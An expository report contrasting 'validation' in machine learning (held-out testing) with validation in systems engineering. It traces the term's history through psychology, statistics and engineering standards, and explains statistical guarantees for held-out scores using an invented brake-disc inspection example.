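# Held-out validation in machine learning and validation in systems engineering

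## What machine learning and systems engineering each mean by validation

"Validation" has different meanings in machine learning and systems engineering. In machine learning, where developers fit a program's behaviour to examples instead of writing it out as rules, validation means scoring a fitted model on examples that were not used to fit it. In systems engineering, the discipline of planning and building complex products such as aircraft, medical devices or railway signalling, it means checking that a finished system does what its users need in its intended use. Fitted models are now used in such products, so both senses can occur in one project, and "we validated the system" may mean either. A plainer name for the machine-learning activity is held-out testing, because it uses held-out data (examples kept back from fitting). Using that name lets "validation" keep its engineering sense.

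### Fitting a model and scoring it

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes an input, such as an email, and returns an output, such as the probability that the email is spam. Developers start with parameters set more or less at random and a collection of training examples, each of which pairs an input with the output that somebody recorded as correct. They then train, or fit, the model by adjusting the parameters until its outputs on these examples are close to the recorded ones.

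Closeness has to be a number before a computer can work on it, and the loss is that number. A loss is a rule, chosen by the developers, for turning the model's output on one example into a measure of how wrong the output is. For models that return probabilities a common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. If the model gave that label a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At 0.5 it is about 0.69, and at 0.1 it is about 2.30, so a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one. Averaged over all n training examples, with x for an input, y for its recorded output, f for the model and θ for its parameters, this gives the training loss:

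L(θ) = (1/n) × [ loss(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ) ]

The training algorithm finds the direction in which a small change to each parameter would lower L, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times or more.

Developers already have the right answers for the training examples, so they need the model to give good outputs on new inputs. A model can have a low training loss and still do badly on those. Suppose that ten measurements scatter a little around a straight line. A polynomial of degree nine has ten adjustable coefficients, so it can pass exactly through all ten points, with a training loss of zero. But it may swing far from the line between the points, and especially beyond them, so it will probably miss an eleventh measurement by a wide margin. The straight line misses most of the ten points slightly but comes much closer to the eleventh.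 Statisticians say that the polynomial overfits, meaning that it reproduces the random scatter in the ten measurements along with the pattern behind them. A model with millions of parameters can overfit on a much larger scale. In the extreme case, it acts as a lookup table that returns the recorded answer for every training example and nonsense for everything else.

The training loss cannot reveal this, since overfitting is exactly what drives it down. Developers therefore keep some of their examples out of the fitting. The usual practice is to divide the collection at random into three parts:

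- The training set supplies the examples for the fitting itself.
- The validation set is for choosing. Developers fit several candidate models, with different sizes or settings or lengths of training, and keep the one that scores best on it.
- The test set stays untouched until the choosing is over, and then gives the finished model its score.

The validation and test sets have to be separate, even though neither is used for fitting, because choosing a model by its score is also a kind of fitting. Suppose fifty worthless models guess at random between two labels, and all are scored on the same hundred examples. Each should get about fifty right, but the luckiest will typically get about sixty-one. If a team picks that model and reports 61% accuracy, the figure will most likely fall back towards 50% on a fresh hundred examples. A test set that played no part in the choice doesn't inflate the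 chosen model's score in this way. It effectively stops being a test set once the developers change the model in light of the test score.

Because the division is random, all three parts come from the same source, which statisticians describe as a probability distribution and call the training distribution. A score on held-out data estimates how well the model would do on new cases from that distribution. The cases the model is used on may differ, for example because the season has changed or the customers are different. This difference is called distribution shift. In addition to ordinary held-out testing, some teams score the finished model on data from another place, time or population, which is called external testing.

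### Requirements, verification and validation

Engineers start from what somebody needs. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) maintains a widely used vocabulary for this, the standard ISO 9000, and the final draft of ISO's *Quality management* (2026) defines a requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory". This is broader than the everyday sense, because a need that nobody wrote down still counts if common practice implies it. A specified requirement is one that somebody has stated, for instance in a document. A specification, the written statement of what a system must do, is a collection of specified requirements. According to a note in the same draft, keeping a customer highly satisfied can also depend on meeting an expectation that is neither stated nor implied nor obligatory, so even by the standard's own account, people may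 want more from a product than anyone has listed.

In 1984, the American software engineer Barry Boehm summarized verification as "Are we building the product right?" and validation as "Are we building the right product?" Engineers verify a product by checking it against its specification, and validate it by checking it against its intended use, meaning the job people want particular users to do with it in particular surroundings.

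The formal definitions of verification and validation are similar enough that a reader can miss the difference. The 2015 edition of ISO 9000 defines both as confirmation through objective evidence. Verification confirms that the product fulfils specified requirements, as CertBetter's vendor guide *What Is the Difference Between Verification and Validation in ISO?* explains. Validation confirms that it fulfils "the requirements for a specific intended use or application", a wording reproduced in *Validation (glossary)* from the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), an online reference work for the profession. The difference is whether somebody has specified the requirements or a use imposes them. ISO's *Quality management* (2026), the fifth edition, replaced the 2015 text in May 2026 and modified some of its definitions. The 2015 wording is still in circulation, and *validation* (2024),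 an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, Electropedia, has it almost unchanged.

A second standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, covers the processes in a system's life from first idea to disposal. Its 2015 edition, which SEBoK also quotes, treats validation as a set of activities for gaining confidence that a system can accomplish its intended use, goals and objectives "in the intended operational environment". A system can meet its specification and still fail in that environment. For example, a hospital might order an infusion pump with an alarm of a stated loudness, and the manufacturer might deliver a pump that reaches that loudness in a quiet laboratory. If nurses cannot hear the alarm on a busy ward, the pump has passed verification but failed validation, because the specified loudness was too low.

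ISO's draft revision of ISO 9000, *Quality management* (2025), warns that "conformity to specification is insufficient if the specification is not what the customer wants". Software engineering course notes from Brigham Young University point out that a team can verify that each phase of development is consistent with the one before it and still build the wrong product.

Validation in systems engineering can take place throughout development, and it does not always require real conditions of use. The BYU notes list among its activities accurately capturing customer requirements, prototyping, making frequent builds that users can try, usability testing and trial releases. Most of these happen long before there is a finished product. A note to the Electropedia entry allows the conditions of use to be "real or simulated", so a flight simulator or a test rig can supply evidence for validation,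 provided that the simulation resembles real use in the relevant respects.

The distinction between verification and validation is less settled than Boehm's questions suggest. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Design and development review, verification and validation* separates them by what they check. Verification checks the outputs of design against the requirements that went into it, and validation checks the resulting product against the requirements for its operation or use. SEBoK treats validation as building on the results of verification. It also quotes a 2004 IEEE software standard whose definition of validation covers both whether the software satisfies the requirements allocated to it and whether it solves the right problem and meets users' needs.

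Metrology, the science of measurement, connects validation most closely to verification. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.45 validation*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology, defines validation as "verification, where the specified requirements are adequate for an intended use". Its example is a procedure for measuring the concentration of nitrogen in water, which a laboratory may also validate for human serum. On this definition, validation includes verification and adds a judgement about whether the requirements suit the intended use. The same measurement could then count as verification alone or as part of a validation, depending on whether anyone has good grounds for thinking that the requirements suit the use. The other definitions are less explicit, but they are compatible with the idea that validation always involves some scrutiny of the specification, while verification takes the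 specification as given.

### A camera that inspects brake discs

Both fields apply to the following invented example. A factory makes brake discs for cars. For years, human inspectors have passed or rejected each disc at the end of the line, and the factory has kept a photograph of every disc with the inspector's verdict. The managers now want a model to do the inspection. A camera will photograph each disc, the model will estimate the probability that the disc should be rejected, and a machine will divert every disc whose probability is above a set threshold. The system's purpose is to ensure that no passed disc fails on the road.

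A machine-learning engineer can validate this model at her desk, using the stored photographs and without handling a disc. She divides the photographs at random into a training set, a validation set and a test set, and fits several candidate models to the inspectors' verdicts on the training set. She uses the validation set to compare the candidates and pick the threshold, then scores the best candidate once on the test set. Her report gives the share of test photographs on which the model and the inspector agreed. If she is careful, she also separates the two kinds of disagreement, because passing a disc that the inspector rejected is more serious than rejecting one that he passed. She may already have chosen a loss that weighs the more serious error more heavily. If the score is good, her field calls the model validated. Otherwise, she collects more photographs or changes the model, then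 fits it again.

A systems engineer with the same assignment first asks who depends on the discs and what they need. Those who depend on them include drivers, the car maker that buys the discs, the garages that fit replacements and the authority that approves cars for the road. He derives requirements from their needs, and some of these requirements concern the model only indirectly. The camera must keep working in the dust and changing light of the factory hall. The machine must keep pace with the line, and an operator must be able to stop it and overrule it. He verifies the system against the written specification one requirement at a time, and one of these could well be a certain rate of agreement with the inspectors.

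Then he turns to validation. He runs the whole installation on the working line, with the operators who will use it, and takes a sample of the discs it passed. He mounts some on a brake dynamometer, a rig that repeatedly spins and brakes a disc to reproduce years of wear. He cuts open or X-rays others to check for flaws beneath the surface. He may also have discs fitted to test cars. After the launch, he arranges for garages to return broken discs, and traces each one back to its photograph and the model's output at the time. He is looking for passed discs that fail. If he finds one, the cause may be the model, a requirement that somebody set too low, or the assumption that a photograph of the surface is enough to judge a disc. In that last case, further training on the same photographs would not help.

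Both engineers are competent, and neither is doing the other's job badly. In summary form their activities compare as follows.

| | Held-out testing | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| Reference for the check | The inspectors' recorded verdicts, compared with the model's outputs by a chosen score | The purpose of the system: no passed disc fails on the road |
| Who sets the reference | The developers, who choose the score, and the inspectors, who supplied the verdicts | Drivers, the car maker, garages and the approving authority |
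| Cases | Photographs kept back at random from the same collection as the training set | Discs from the working line, on test rigs and in service |
| Time of the check | During development and once at its end | From early prototypes to acceptance, and on into service |
| Consequence of failure | The developers change the data, the settings or the model, and fit again | The buyers refuse or restrict the system, and the engineers may rewrite the requirements |

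The inspectors' verdicts stand in for how each disc will behave in a car, which nobody can tell from a photograph archive. A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that developers optimise or score in place of what people want, and agreement with the inspectors is one. This report examines the claim that held-out testing is, in engineering terms, verification against a proxy objective, and that machine learning therefore uses "validation" for what engineers call verification. The claim has two parts, and a critic can accept either without the other. The first is that scoring a model on held-out data is a form of verification, because it compares a product with a requirement fixed in advance and does not examine the requirement itself. The second is that the loss or accuracy on recorded labels is a substitute for the goal.

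## The written record of how one word came to have two meanings

Some of the earliest held-out testing on record comes from psychology and education, where researchers built tests to pick employees, students and soldiers. These researchers already used "valid" as a technical term. Many worried that the measure they checked a test against was only a stand-in for the success they cared about. That worry is an older form of the claim that a score on recorded labels is only a stand-in for the real goal.

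### Validity and the criterion problem

A selection test is useful if people who score well on it go on to do well. To check this, a psychologist needs a measure of doing well, which psychologists call the criterion. Bingham and Freyd (1926), in their manual *Procedures in employment psychology*, suggested output, rate of promotion, length of service and ratings, among others. They wrote that such measures could be used to "check the validity of predictions" made from tests. The usual check was a correlation, a number that is 0 when test scores and criterion have no linear relation and 1 when they rise together in a perfect straight line. If a test had a correlation of 0.5 with job ratings, psychologists said it had a validity of 0.5.

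Validation in this sense did not require held-out data. Bingham and Freyd describe how the United States Army validated its trade tests during the First World War. Testers checked how well each test item separated men whom employers or fellow tradesmen knew to be novices, apprentices, journeymen or experts. The men's standing in the trade was the criterion, so the validation depended on employers and colleagues having judged them correctly.

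Criteria often turned out to be poor. Investigators of college admissions first used students' marks as the criterion, but Bingham and Freyd report that marks were usually not a sound enough guide to what the students were accomplishing. Another investigation ended because it had no sound criterion. The choice of criterion could also affect which tests looked valid. Bingham and Freyd expected objective measures of manual skill to agree better with performance tests, and ratings to agree better with personality tests. A factory that replaced output counts with foremen's ratings might therefore find a different test valid, even though the work had not changed.

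Psychologists came to call this the criterion problem. The American psychologist Robert Thorndike gave it a well-known form in his 1949 book *Personnel Selection*, where he called the complete final goal of selection the "ultimate criterion". An airline, for example, may want pilots who will fly safely for thirty years, but a psychologist who has to judge a test this year cannot wait that long and uses grades from flying school instead. Thorndike regarded such early measures as partial substitutes for the ultimate criterion. *Selection*, Bechtoldt's 1951 survey of the field, also uses "ultimate" for the final measure of success. In machine learning terms, the thirty years of safe flying are the goal and the flying-school grades are a proxy objective.

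Austin and Villanova (1992), in *The Criterion Problem*, reviewed 75 years of this worry and observed that most, if not all, of the pioneers of industrial psychology had addressed it. They described criteria as measures that "attempt to capture" differences in how people do their jobs, so a criterion may fail to capture them. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, proposed strategies for evaluating the criterion measures themselves, and noted that a measure's merits can depend on what an organization wants from it. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, the field's professional body in the United States, also covers the problem in its teaching material. Its *Criterion Theory and Development* (2018) gives the example of a predictor that improves outcomes in one part of an organization and harms them in another.

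### From trying out a predictor to tuning a model

Psychologists began holding data out for a different reason. An employer who gives applicants ten tests needs a rule for combining the scores. The standard method, multiple regression, finds the weights that best predict the criterion in the sample at hand. The correlation between this weighted sum and the criterion is the multiple correlation. Overfitting makes it too high as a forecast, and psychologists of the time called this effect shrinkage because the correlation shrank when they applied the same weights to new people.

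In 1931 S. C. Larson divided a sample at random, worked out the weights on one part and tried them on the other, in order to measure the shrinkage. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, tells this history and calls Larson's inferences from his results "statistically reckless". They provoked R. J. Wherry to publish a formula for the correction in the same year. In the version that Herzberg (1969), in *The Parameters of Cross-Validation*, gives, with N people, n tests and a multiple correlation of r in the sample, the estimated square of the correlation in the whole population is:

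1 − [(N − 1) / (N − n − 1)] × (1 − r²)

Suppose that 50 people take 10 tests and that r² is 0.40, so r is about 0.63. The formula gives about 0.25, a correlation of 0.50. This estimates how well the best possible weights for the whole population would do, but the employer has only the weights from these 50 people. To estimate how well those weights would do on other people, Herzberg gives a second formula, which multiplies the subtracted term by (N + n + 1)/N. The result is about 0.08, a correlation of 0.28. Formulas of this kind rest on assumptions that are often hard to satisfy, so many early investigators instead applied their weights to a second sample and computed the correlation there.

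In 1941, Paul Horst tested predictions of success in marriage on a second sample of couples. The predictions were less accurate in this "check" sample than in the "original" sample, and the size of the drop depended strongly on how he had built the predictor. Success in marriage is especially hard to measure, and a check sample can only show whether a predictor also agrees with the chosen measure in other couples. If the measure is bad, the predictor may agree with it equally well in both samples.

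The term "cross-validation" was in use by 1951, when Charles Mosier, Edward Cureton, Raymond Katzell and Wherry contributed to a symposium on "the need and means of cross-validation". Herzberg, who cites Mosier's paper for the term, calls the sample that supplies the weights the derivation sample, the second sample the validation sample, and the correlation in the second sample the cross-validity. The word "validation" here seems to come from psychologists' existing usage. It still means correlating predictions with a criterion, but the weights now come from another sample.

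Herzberg uses the validation sample only to compute a final score, not to choose between predictors. Machine learning researchers would now call it a test set. Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace had a similar idea in 1963, when they used statistics to decide who wrote the disputed Federalist papers. In a passage that Stone quotes, they describe "validating" sets of data as "uncontaminated by the selection and weighting processes".

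Stone's own contribution was to bring choosing into the procedure. He started from a method that Mosteller and John Tukey had described in 1968, which sets aside one case, fits a predictor to the rest, scores it on the missing case and repeats this for every case in the sample. Stone added a setting, α, which might control how far to pull each prediction towards the overall average. If f₋ᵢ is the predictor fitted without case i, the score for each α is:

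C(α) = (1/n) × [ loss(f₋₁(x₁; α), y₁) + … + loss(f₋ₙ(xₙ; α), yₙ) ]

where n is now the number of cases. The statistician picks the α with the lowest C(α). That lowest value is likely to flatter the chosen setting, just as the luckiest of fifty guessing models looks better than it is. To assess the choice, Stone therefore removes one case, repeats the whole process of choosing on the remaining n − 1, and scores the result on the removed case. He does this for each case in turn and averages the losses. The score for each case then comes from a predictor that the case did not help to fit or to choose. With a small sample this "two-deep" analysis does roughly what separate validation and test sets do with a large one.

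By the mid-1990s, textbooks on neural networks described using separate sets of data to tune a model and to assess it. Warren Sarle collected the definitions in *comp.ai.neural-nets FAQ, Part 1 of 7* (2002), part of a list of questions and answers he maintained for an internet discussion group. The best known are from Brian Ripley's 1996 book *Pattern Recognition and Neural Networks*. Ripley defines the validation set as examples used to tune a classifier, for instance to choose its number of hidden units (the internal elements of a neural network), and the test set as examples used only to assess it. Christopher Bishop had described the same arrangement in a textbook a year earlier.

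In Ripley's scheme, the validation set is used for what Stone's title calls "choice" and the test set for what it calls "assessment". Herzberg had used "validation" for the final check, so the word had moved to the tuning that comes before it. None of these writers argues for the change. According to Walston, Seki and colleagues (2024), in *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine*, Ripley's definitions reflect practices that became standard in the field, but medical researchers often kept the older sense. Sarle complained that the machine-learning literature often swapped the names "validation set" and "test set", and called this the "most blatant example of the terminological confusion" in artificial intelligence research.

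### What statisticians doubted and what they took as given

In a footnote on his first page, Stone prefers "assessment" to "validation", which he says has "a ring of excessive confidence about it". He still uses "validation" for a subsample of one case. In his sketch of conventional statistical practice, he also uses it for a follow-up on future or additional data "drawn from the area of applicability", which is closer to external testing.

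Several of his colleagues had similar doubts. Stone ends his paper with quotations, including one from the statistician Francis Anscombe, who wanted to drop "valid" from the statistical vocabulary and thought the only real validation was "confirmation by independent observations". When Stone read the paper to the Royal Statistical Society in December 1973, George Barnard spoke of methods that "require validation, or rather assessment". Ronald Hocking remarked in the published discussion that cross-validation "only simulates validation", though he thought it better than nothing. These statisticians were already reluctant to treat a score on set-aside data as validation because such data come from the same sample as the rest. They did not mention the criterion.

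Stone pays much less attention to the criterion. His method needs "some selected loss function", but he does not discuss how to select it. He allows one loss for choosing α and another for assessing the result. In a simulation with samples of seven numbers, he found that the best loss for choosing α was often different from the one used for assessment. But he writes that the loss for assessment "should reasonably be considered fixed". In the discussion, Philip Dawid asked how reliable cross-validatory assessment was, and he also began by taking the loss function as given.

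Barnard came closest to the psychologists' worry when he objected that cross-validation tends to presuppose the form of the answer. Researchers had used it to check rules that sort individuals into two classes, and in his view a practical problem almost never requires such a classification. A probability for each individual would usually be more useful, and averaging those probabilities would estimate how common a class is better than counting the individuals assigned to it. A classifier could therefore have an excellent cross-validated error rate and still give the wrong kind of answer. In his written reply, Stone addressed other points Barnard had made, but not this one.

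Stone's examples may explain why. In one, he predicts the batting averages of 14 baseball players for the rest of a season from 45 turns at bat each, and the quantity he scores is the quantity he wants to know. A method meant to work for any measured outcome cannot determine whether someone has picked the right one, and Stone could reasonably leave that to whoever brought him the problem. The difficulty comes when people apply the method to job success or brake discs without asking whether they have chosen the right criterion.

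Later statistical papers mostly continued in this way. Picard and Cook (1984), in *Cross-validation of regression models*, kept Stone's word "assessment" and asked how to judge predictive ability when the analyst has also selected the variables. Efron and Tibshirani (1997) asked how to use a set of observations with recorded responses to estimate a rule's error on future responses. *Cross-Validation Methods* (2000), a review in a journal of mathematical psychology, related accuracy to sample size and the number of predictors. All three started with the outcome already chosen, and the main line of work from Stone onwards seems to have done the same, though this is only a handful of papers and a statistician may well have written about the criterion elsewhere.

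The two subjects became separate even within psychology. Herzberg defines the criterion as the variable to be predicted, and much of his study uses simulated data, where the criterion is whatever the computer generates. Cascio and Aguinis (2005), in *Test Development and Use*, cover criterion measures and cross-validation as two of five distinct areas of practice. Some psychologists did criticize held-out testing, but on other grounds. *Fooling Yourself with Cross-Validation*, a paper from New York University, reports a small simulation in which results from unrepresentative samples were known to be invalid in the population, yet held up well when the researcher split each sample and checked one part against the other. This criticism concerns who was in the sample, and even a perfectly representative sample would not solve the criterion problem.

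Stone's footnote seems to have had little influence. *A little more than half a century ago* (UCL Department of Statistical Science, 2024) traces citations of his paper from statistics journals to specialized fields such as chemometrics, and later to general science journals. It also says that people seldom keep in mind his distinction between assessment and validation.

### Boehm's distinction and the standards after it

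Barry Boehm presented his distinction between verification and validation in a 1979 conference paper and published a revised account in the magazine *IEEE Software* in 1984. Both papers concern checking requirements and designs before a finished program exists. His longer definition of validation from this period refers to a product's fitness or worth for its operational mission. He connected "verification" with the Latin for "truth" and "validation" with the Latin for "to be worth".

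Boehm's reasons were largely economic. A mistake in the requirements costs little to correct on paper but may cost a hundred times as much after delivery. He therefore wanted engineers to use interviews, scenarios and prototypes to check the specification early for completeness, consistency, feasibility and testability. This is almost the reverse of Stone's procedure, which holds the loss for assessment fixed and examines the predictor.

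The standards did not adopt Boehm's wording consistently. The 1990 software engineering glossary from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) defines verification as checking that the products of a development phase satisfy the conditions set at the start of that phase. It defines validation as checking, during or at the end of development, whether a system satisfies its specified requirements. If a contract specified 95% accuracy on held-out photographs, a test of that accuracy could count as validation under this glossary. ISO's 1994 quality vocabulary tied validation to the requirements for a specific intended use, and the 2015 edition of ISO 9000 kept that link. IEEE's 2004 software standard included both ideas. The claim that machine learning uses "validation" for what engineers call verification therefore fits Boehm and ISO well but the 1990 IEEE glossary rather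 poorly.

Psychologists were validating tests against criteria by 1926 and cross-validating them by 1951. Boehm's distinction was in print by 1979, and researchers were using validation sets for tuning by 1995. Any of these usages may be older than its first known appearance. The statistical use is several decades older than Boehm's papers, so it cannot have begun with computer scientists taking "validation" from him and weakening it.

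Whether one usage led to another is harder to establish. Citations give some evidence of descent. On the statistical side they connect the sources up to 1974, since Herzberg cites Larson and Mosier, and Stone cites all three. The link from Stone to Ripley is less certain, because the definitions that Sarle reproduces contain no mention of a predecessor. Many users of the method don't know its history anyway. *Cross-validation*, an online page of notes and references, includes a complaint about meeting many people who think computer scientists invented the method. There is no known citation between the psychologists and Boehm in either direction. Both may have taken "valid" from ordinary English, where it had been in use long before.

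## What statistical theory says a held-out score proves

The statisticians who followed Stone took the outcome and the loss as given, and asked how far an analyst could trust a score on held-out cases. For the simplest situation, an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives the answer. It holds for any model, regardless of its size or how it was trained, and for any source of data. But it applies only to the average loss, measured by the developers' own rule, on further cases from the source that supplied the held-out data. For the brake-disc factory, this is the rate at which the model would disagree with the inspectors on more photographs like those in the archive. Inferring from this how often the model misjudges discs on the road takes assumptions that Hoeffding's inequality does not supply.

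### The guarantee for a single model

Suppose a team finishes a model and then scores it on n held-out cases. The measured error is the average loss on those cases. The true error is the average that the team would get from an endless supply of new cases from the same distribution, so nobody can observe it directly. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list three conditions for inferring the true error from the measured one. The held-out cases must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. Hoeffding's inequality puts a number on "enough". If the loss on each case lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

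|measured error − true error| ≤ √[ ln(2/δ) / (2n) ]

Here δ is the risk of being wrong that the team will accept. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.0136, a margin of 1.36 percentage points. If the measured error is 2.0%, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that the true error lies between 0.64% and 3.36%. Because n is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many cases. A margin of 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.8 million cases.

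When the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) treats each held-out case as the toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with a probability equal to the true error. The question is then how much the share of "wrong" results in n tosses can differ from that probability. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) gives a derivation, described in words below, that covers any loss between 0 and 1.

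1. Take the gap between the true error and the measured error, multiply it by a positive number λ, and raise e to that power. The result is always positive, and it is very large whenever the gap is large.
2. Work out how big this quantity can be on average. Because the cases are independent, its average is a product of n averages, one for each case. Hoeffding showed that for a loss between 0 and 1 each of these is at most e^(λ²/8n²), so the product is at most e^(λ²/8n).
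3. Apply Markov's inequality, by which a quantity that is never negative exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. (If more than one household in twenty earned over twenty times the average income, those households alone would push the average above itself.)
4. Take logarithms and divide by λ. Except with probability δ, the gap is at most λ/(8n) + ln(1/δ)/λ. The value of λ that makes this sum smallest is √(8n × ln(1/δ)), and the sum is then √[ln(1/δ)/(2n)].
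5. Repeat the argument for a measured error that is too high instead of too low. Allowing a risk of δ/2 in each direction turns ln(1/δ) into ln(2/δ).

The argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so it applies equally well to a straight line and a network with billions of parameters. But the model must be fixed first, because only then can its errors on the held-out cases count as independent draws. The proof in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) therefore begins by fixing one classifier.

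For accurate models, Hoeffding's margin is wider than it needs to be. Langford gives the example of a rain forecaster that is wrong on 38 days out of 100. At 90% confidence, Hoeffding's formula puts its true error between 26% and 50%, while an exact calculation with the binomial distribution puts it between 30% and 47%. The difference grows as errors become rarer. For 200 errors in 10,000 cases, the exact 95% interval runs from about 1.7% to 2.3%. Langford also warns against the common shortcut of taking two standard deviations on either side of the score. If a model makes no errors on the held-out cases, the shortcut gives an interval of zero width, even though a finite sample cannot prove that the model is perfect.

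Langford says the only assumption in his account that can't be verified is that examples are drawn independently from the distribution. Suppose that the 10,000 test photographs of brake discs come from 200 batches of castings, and that discs from the same batch are so alike that the model gets either all of them right or all of them wrong. The team then has only 200 independent cases, and the margin is 9.6 points. Dividing the photographs at random would also put discs from most batches in both the training set and the test set, so the score would measure performance on batches the model had already been trained on.

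The inequality also requires the loss to be bounded. Minus the logarithm of a probability has no upper limit, so the inequality doesn't cover it unless the developers cap it. Some of the finite-sample results for cross-validation have the same restriction, and *Cross-validation* expresses nervousness about it. The repeated fits in cross-validation also share most of their training data. With ten parts, any two training sets have eight-ninths of their cases in common. Gorriz therefore warns against treating the ten scores as ten independent experiments, and shows that adding more parts doesn't necessarily add evidence.

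### Choosing the best of many models

Teams usually score more than one model. Suppose a team scores 1,000 finished models on the same 10,000 cases and keeps the best. The winner's score is likely to overstate how well it would do on new cases, as with the luckiest of the fifty guessing models.

The usual remedy is the union bound, which *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, applies to exactly this use of a validation set. The chance that at least one of 1,000 estimates is badly wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. If the team wants a total risk of 5%, it can therefore allow each model a risk of 0.005%. For M models the margin becomes:

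√[ ln(2M/δ) / (2n) ]

With M = 1,000 models, the margin is 2.30 points. We can be 95% confident that every one of the 1,000 scores, including the best model's, is within 2.30 points of its true value. The margin grows slowly with the number of models because it depends on M only through its logarithm. A million models would need a margin of 2.96 points.

This works only if all the models were fixed before anyone looked at the held-out cases. The team can pick the model with the best score, but it can't use the scores to decide which models to build.

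### Building new models in response to scores

In practice, a team tries a model, sees its score, changes something and tries again. The second model depends on the held-out cases, because a different held-out set would have given a different score and perhaps led to a different change. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) call this adaptive use in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, and show with an experiment how much it can distort held-out scores.

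One experiment used 20,000 generated cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label set by a simulated coin toss. No model can predict such labels with more than 50% accuracy. Half of the cases served as the training set and half as the held-out set. A hypothetical analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, and kept those whose correlation had the same sign and a minimum size in the held-out set as well. About one attribute in twenty passes both checks by luck. The analyst then built a classifier in which 500 of these attributes voted on each label. It scored over 63% on the held-out set but 50% on fresh data. The held-out score was therefore off by 13 points, while the guarantee for a fixed model would have allowed an error of 1.36 points.

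*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a deliberate way to inflate a held-out score in a machine-learning competition, where participants submit predicted labels and a public leaderboard shows their scores. A cheat can submit k lists of random labels, keep those that score above 50%, and then submit their majority vote. Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final score exceeds chance by an amount proportional to √(k/n), where n is the number of hidden labels, though the cheat has learned nothing that would help predict new cases.

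The union bound still works here if it covers every model the team might have built. With 10,000 held-out cases and a right-or-wrong loss, a score can take 10,001 values. If the team would respond to each value differently, there are 10,001 possible second models, 10,001² possible third models, and so on. For the thousandth model the margin is about 68 points, which is too wide to be useful. Blum and Hardt use the same counting to find a remedy. The number of possible models depends on how much the team learns from each score, so an organizer can restore a useful guarantee by revealing less.

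Their algorithm, the Ladder, compares each new submission with the best score so far. If the new error is lower by more than a set step, the algorithm publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. With a step of 5 points, the error can fall at most twenty times before it reaches zero, so nearly all answers are repeats and carry little information. Blum and Hardt prove that the published best score is close to the true error of the best model so far, with a margin that shrinks roughly as the cube root of n. For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 cases, their theorem gives a margin of about 16 points, which is much better than 68 and much worse than 2.30.

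The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score, not the score of every submission. Blum and Hardt did not guarantee every score because earlier results suggest that no efficient algorithm can do so for much more than n² adaptive questions. The guarantee also assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if a participant had ten accounts, the organizer would need about ten times as much data.

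Dwork and colleagues propose a different algorithm, Thresholdout, often called the reusable holdout. The analyst may study the training set freely but can reach the held-out set only through the algorithm. When she asks about a model, Thresholdout compares the model's average on the training set with its average on the held-out set. If the two are close, she gets only the training average. If they are far apart, she gets the held-out average with some random noise added. The algorithm stops answering after it has given a fixed number of these noisy answers. The noise makes the answers differentially private, meaning that replacing any single held-out case would hardly change the probability of any answer. The analyst therefore cannot learn the quirks of particular cases well enough to exploit them.

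In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting. When the researchers planted 20 weakly informative attributes among the 10,000, she still found a good classifier. The formal guarantee allows the number of questions to grow exponentially with n, as long as few of them count against the budget. But the constants are large. For 1,000 questions, a budget of ten, 95% confidence and a margin of 10 points, the theorem requires about 17 million held-out cases. For 1,000 models fixed in advance, the union bound requires 530 at the same confidence and margin. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the settings in their proof for direct use, and their experiment used looser ones.

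All of these figures are worst cases, and they don't imply that ordinary teams overfit this badly. Blum and Hardt suggest that many may not, because a team that uses the held-out set only to check whether its latest model clearly beats the previous best is in effect already following the Ladder's rule. Experiments are needed to tell whether repeated use has misled researchers.

### Three parts of the gap between score and use

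The factory wants to know how often the installed system makes the wrong decision about a disc. The real loss is 1 if the machine passes a disc that would fail on the road or rejects one that would have lasted, and 0 otherwise. The proxy loss is 1 if the model disagrees with the inspector. The table below uses invented numbers and assumes we know whether each disc would fail on the road.

| Quantity | Discs | Compared with | Error |
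|---|---|---|---|
| Real error in use | Discs now on the line | What the disc would do on the road | 9.0% |
| Real error on the original source | Discs like those in the archive | What the disc would do on the road | 5.0% |
| Disagreement with the inspectors | Discs like those in the archive | The inspectors' verdicts | 2.1% |
| Held-out score | The 10,000 test photographs | The inspectors' verdicts | 2.0% |

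The team sees only the bottom row. The gap between what it sees and what it wants to know is 9.0 − 2.0 = 7.0 points, and it breaks up as follows:

(9.0 − 5.0) + (5.0 − 2.1) + (2.1 − 2.0) = 4.0 + 2.9 + 0.1

The 4.0 points come from distribution shift. Perhaps the factory has changed its foundry since the inspectors judged the archived discs, and the new castings have unfamiliar flaws. The 2.9 points are the difference between the real loss and the proxy loss, and the cause may be cracks under the surface that no inspector could see. The last 0.1 is sampling error, because the test photographs happened to be slightly easier than average for their source.

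This is arithmetic and needs no assumptions, because the middle quantities cancel. Any part can be negative. For instance, if the new foundry made better discs than the old one, the shift could benefit the factory.

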